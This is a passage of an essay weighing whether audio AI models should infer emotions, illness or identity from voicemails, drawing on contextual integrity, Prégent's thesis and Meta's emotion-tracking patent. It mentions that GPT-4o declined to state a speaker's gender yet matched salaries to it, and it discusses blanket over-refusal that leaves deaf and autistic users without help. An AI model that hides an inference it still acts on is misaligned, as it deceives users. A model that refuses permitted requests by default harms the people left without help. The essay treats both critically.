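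An authority can have the best reason to ask about a voice, such as identifying a kidnapper from a ransom call, but can also do the most damage with the answer. InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026) recounts the case of Melissa Lucio, whom Texas sentenced to death in 2008 after a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted gaze meant guilt. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can read guilt from a face helped to halt the execution in 2022, but this year an appeals court declined to overturn the verdict. Although a person made that judgment, and not from her voice, the case shows how long a suspect may need to contest such a reading, even when everyone knows who made it and on what grounds. *Leave Us Alone, But Also Let Us Be Opaque* (Bouchagiar, 2026) proposes a "right to opacity" in response to emotional surveillance by the police.

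### The case for refusing

If a friend says "He sounds annoyed", people take it as an opinion. If software says it, they may take it as a measurement, even though models identify emotion and illness poorly. Instead of refusing, a model could answer less confidently and admit that it can't tell irritation from haste. That works for someone who reads the whole reply, but the caveat is lost if a company stores only the label.

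People also have little control over what their voices reveal. A caller who doesn't mention an illness may still sound hoarse. This is a weak case for refusing to infer mood or a heavy cold, since listeners have always noticed such things and nobody expects them to pretend otherwise. The case is much stronger where software can do what an ordinary listener can't, such as picking one stranger's voice out of thousands, because people have had no reason to guard against that when leaving a message.

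Fast inference makes it possible to profile people in bulk. Listening to 10,000 ten-second voicemails would take a person about 28 hours. Software running at a hundred times normal speed would finish in about 17 minutes, and could check the same recordings for a different trait the next day.

A chatbot's refusal mostly stops a friend with one voicemail, because a company with 10,000 voicemails has other tools. Refusals probably matter more for people in between, such as a landlord with voicemails from 40 applicants. The landlord won't buy a voice analysis system but may well try a chatbot already on their phone.

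### Contextual integrity

If a friend and a manager ask the same question about the same recording, only the manager's question may seem wrong. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers an explanation. On this view, privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the setting, not that it stays secret. The theory describes a flow by its sender, subject, recipient, type of information and transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as confidentiality.

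Suppose a patient with a hoarse voice leaves her doctor a message to cancel an appointment, and the doctor notices that she sounds ill. This doesn't break medical norms, because patients expect doctors to notice signs of illness and keep them confidential. But if the practice's phone supplier runs the same message through an illness detector and sells the result to an insurer, the information has gone to someone other than her doctor and is no longer confidential.

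That departure from the norm only raises a suspicion. The second step is to ask whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of medicine at least as well as the old one. Selling the result doesn't, if only because patients would stop leaving messages. The doctor's own use of a tested detector would also be new, but it might meet that standard.

A trained refusal typically depends on only one of the five elements of contextual integrity, the type of information, because the model rarely has information about the other four. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining what is wrong with a blanket refusal than for deciding what a model should do.

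The theory also has trouble with practices that have become normal. *Emotional privacy* (Prégent, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, gives the example of a hospital that has written emotion checks on its surgeons into its safety protocols. The checks now match the hospital's norms, so the first step may not flag them. Friendship poses the opposite problem because it has hardly any formal norms to compare a new practice with.

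Another gap is purpose. In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi asked US adults to judge 56 scenarios in which an employer or a healthcare provider used AI to infer their emotions. The scenarios combined two settings, two kinds of data and 14 purposes. One sample of 300 people was representative of the country by sex, age and race. A second sample of 385 consisted of people of colour, people of minority genders and people with mental illness.

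Judgments were generally unfavourable but varied with the purpose. At work, people were more positive about uses meant to improve safety or support the mental health of a whole group, and more negative about medical diagnosis. Roemmich and Andalibi therefore want to add purpose to the theory as a sixth element.

All the scenarios assumed consent and confidentiality, so a lack of either can't explain the unfavourable judgments. This suggests that a consent form wouldn't satisfy many people. However, participants judged imagined situations, none of which involved a friend asking about a friend.

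The sample from minority groups was more worried about privacy than the representative sample, but also more positive about uses that could improve support or access to care. People in these groups may therefore be harmed more by both careless answers and blanket refusals.

### If the answers were always right

Much of the case for refusing is that the model's inferences may be wrong. Prégent notes that the EU's AI Act also justifies its limits on emotion recognition mainly by unreliable technology and the handling of data. Those reasons would weaken as the technology improved, so in the thesis Prégent asks whether anything would still be wrong with software that read emotions correctly.

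Leiden University's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) presents two of Prégent's scenarios. In one, software flags a surgeon as emotionally unstable when she arrives to operate. She is going through a divorce and is worried about one of her children, but has set both concerns aside. Her employer stops her from operating, and she has to describe her private life to defend her fitness for work. In the other, a government representative apologises for a fatal incident, and software shows the public that the representative feels no real regret.

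Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, sets out the reasoning behind such cases:

1. People express emotions partly in order to do things. They apologise, reassure a frightened child or smile politely at a tiresome colleague.
2. These acts don't require a matching feeling. A father can calm his daughter while he is frightened himself, and someone can mean an apology while still irritated.
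3. They work because the listener can't see exactly what lies underneath and has to interpret the expression in context.
4. Software that displays the feeling invites the listener to judge the expression by whether it matches. The apology then fails, although the person meant it and intended to act on it.

More accuracy makes this worse, so accuracy can't justify the software. Prégent concludes that regulators should ask how a use of the technology affects apologies, reassurance and similar practices, as well as whether its output is correct.

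The surgeon is a less clear example than the apology. The software is right about her distress, but the hospital may be wrong to infer that she can't operate. If the software also predicted surgical mistakes correctly, the hospital would have a strong reason to stop her from operating, however much privacy she lost.

One objection is that people would adapt, as they have to other technologies that expose them. Prégent replies that new customs wouldn't replace what was lost, because people could no longer commit to forgiving someone before they felt forgiving. This seems too pessimistic. Long-married couples can often tell that an apology is grudging, and they accept it anyway, though strangers and voters may be less generous.

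People also read each other's emotions constantly, so it isn't obvious why software shouldn't be allowed to. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg made a similar point about security cameras, comparing them to a person watching the street from a window. Prégent answers that human readings are tentative and open to correction during the conversation, while error-free software would be systematic and one-sided. Small improvements can add up to a different practice, as they did when mobile phones became smartphones. But Prégent assumes by definition that error-free systems amount to a different practice, which is much of what Ryberg would dispute.

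Some people might welcome software that exposes liars and manipulators. Prégent accepts that close scrutiny may be justified in a few high-stakes settings with their own rules and accountability, but not in everyday life.

For audio language models, the argument is strongest against constant, real-time readings, such as a mood label beside each face in a video call. Answering a single question about a single voicemail reveals far less about anyone's emotional life. Prégent also treats self-monitoring as a separate case. In one of the thesis's scenarios, a man uses an emotion app for self-care, and a notification reading "arousal 87%" appears where his friends can see it. Prégent suggests showing the reading only when he opens the app.

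For other inferences, perfect accuracy would help some people and harm others. A test that never made mistakes about illness would greatly benefit patients, but it would also let an employer turn away everyone with early Parkinson's disease. A perfect speaker identification system would work as well for a stalker as for the police. A person whom software wrongly flags today can argue that it is unreliable, but a person flagged by perfect software could argue only that nobody should have sought the information.

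### What a refusal costs

A deaf person who reads the transcript "Fine, do what you want" can't tell whether the speaker was giving permission or ending an argument, which a hearing listener would usually know at once. An autistic user may hear the tone but be unsure what people normally mean by it. Even Prégent accepts that the technology could help some people recognise emotions.

The people who most need an answer may be least able to notice a wrong one. Current models rely heavily on the wording, so a deaf user who asks about tone may get an interpretation of the transcript they have already read, presented as information about the sound. This is a serious problem with today's models and a reason to test the feature with deaf and autistic users, which would be pointless under a blanket refusal. Direct evidence from either group about voice inference seems scarce. The survey by Roemmich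 and Andalibi comes closest because it included people with mental illness.

Refusals can also stop a model from responding to distress. Suppose a user is crying and says, "I'm fine, just set an alarm for six." If the model sets the alarm and ignores the crying, it may miss someone in danger. But the user may have said "I'm fine" deliberately to avoid discussing it, which is the kind of control over expression that Prégent wants to protect. The model could mention the crying once, offer help and accept the user's answer. This respects the user's choice better than pretending not to notice, as long as the system doesn't record the crying.

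The argument from honesty is that a model shouldn't conceal what it has detected. Whether a refusal is honest depends on how the model phrases it. A model that is able to guess gender can truthfully say "I don't guess people's gender from their voices." But "I can't tell" would have been false of GPT-4o, which declined to state a speaker's gender but could match salaries to it when instructed. Keeping an observation private isn't dishonest in itself, and a doctor who notices a stranger's tremor on a train doesn't have to mention it. But the comparison fails if the model goes on to use the trait, for example to decide whether to hire the speaker.

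For some questions, such as one about a speaker's religion, "I can't tell" is the honest answer.

Users who meet a refusal may turn to a tool with weaker safeguards, such as one of the many open models that rarely refuse. This is a good argument against refusing a worried friend, who will probably guess or find another app. It is less persuasive for harmful requests, because many people act on impulse and give up when something takes effort, and because a company that gives a harmful answer is still the one giving it, even if others would have done the same. How many users would switch is unknown.

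### What companies stand to gain

In July 2026, news outlets reported that Meta had applied for a patent on a device that listens to its wearer and tracks their emotions. Meta filed the application in December 2025, and the patent hasn't been granted. The Hacker News (2026) notes that no product uses the idea and Meta hasn't announced one.

Meta's patent filing describes a machine learning model that would "interpret verbal and nonverbal cues to determine emotional indicators", as quoted in 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions*. The Next Web's *Meta patented an AI system that listens to your voice all day* (2026) lists tone, pace, pauses and breathing among the cues. The system could link moods to places and activities, and could report that the wearer seems happier around the time they take their medication. Meta presents the system as a way to improve fitness coaching.

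A wearer who buys such a device to learn about their own moods belongs in the first row of the table, where the speaker consents and benefits. But if Meta also keeps the record, the wearer belongs in the third row as well, where a company is learning about a customer. People talking nearby might be recorded even though they haven't bought anything.

Meta would have an obvious use for the data in advertising, which brought in $55 billion of its $56 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Gil (2026) in *Meta's Social Media Empire Is Under Siege*. Knowing when someone is stressed or cheerful could help an advertiser decide when to show an ad. This use is speculation, as the filing's stated purpose is better workouts. A Meta spokesperson also said that the company's patents often cover concepts that "may or may not be implemented".

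Amazon has also filed a patent to track emotions through voice, and Nvidia has filed one to infer them from audio, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026). Amazon also sold a wristband, the Halo Band, that analysed its wearer's tone of voice. The Next Web reports that Amazon launched it in 2020, removed the microphones from the next model after a public backlash and ended the product line in 2023. So public opinion can restrain a company, at least when customers know that a product has a microphone.

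Companies have an incentive to infer emotion without telling users. A voice assistant that refuses to tell a user "You sound stressed" looks careful, but the company behind it could still use the inferred stress to choose an advertisement. Developers also have a selfish reason to refuse too much. A model that calls a stranger mentally ill may end up in the news, but hardly anyone reports on a deaf user who asked about a voicemail and got no answer. A company's refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of how much it cares about the people whose voices it processes.

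### Three replies to one question

Suppose the caller who is running late speaks quickly and loudly, with traffic in the background. The friend who receives the message asks a model, "Is he annoyed with me?" The model could refuse, give a hedged answer or describe what is audible.

| Reply | Example | What the friend learns | What a company could store if it asked about thousands of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
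| Refusal | "I don't judge people's feelings from recordings." | Nothing about the caller | Nothing |
| Hedged answer | "Some listeners might hear irritation, but he may just be in a hurry." | How the message might come across | "Irritated" |
| Description | "He speaks fast and loudly, and there is traffic behind him." | What to listen for | Pace and volume, from which it could calculate a mood score |

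People can check the description in a way they can't check "irritated". If the caller gets through his 14 words in four seconds, anyone with a stopwatch can confirm that he is speaking at 210 words a minute. The friend can also add what the model doesn't know, such as that the caller always talks like this. The distinction can also matter legally at work, because the European Commission treats detecting a raised voice differently from concluding that someone is angry.

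But descriptions aren't neutral. "Fast" implies a comparison, and a speaker from a place where people talk quickly may sound fast only to outsiders. "Loud" may mean that the speaker held the phone close to their mouth. The features a model reports can also imply a conclusion it never states. If it reports a trembling voice, sniffing and long pauses, most readers will infer that the speaker is crying.

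A description also does little to prevent profiling. A company whose model won't label a speaker "angry" can ask for pitch, pace and volume, and infer the emotion from them itself. That takes more work than storing a label, but it is routine for a programmer.

How well describing a voice works depends on the question. It works well for questions about illness, where "hoarse, with frequent coughing" is enough for a friend to call back and ask. If asked who is speaking, a model can say that the voice is low and slightly rough without naming anyone. If the question is about the speaker's origin, describing the vowels would either be useless to a layperson or indirectly name the accent.

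Describing only how a voice sounds helps some users much more than others. A deaf user learns something from "fast and loud", though perhaps not how a hearing person would take it. An autistic user may have already noticed the speed and volume and be asking what they usually mean, which only a hedged interpretation addresses.
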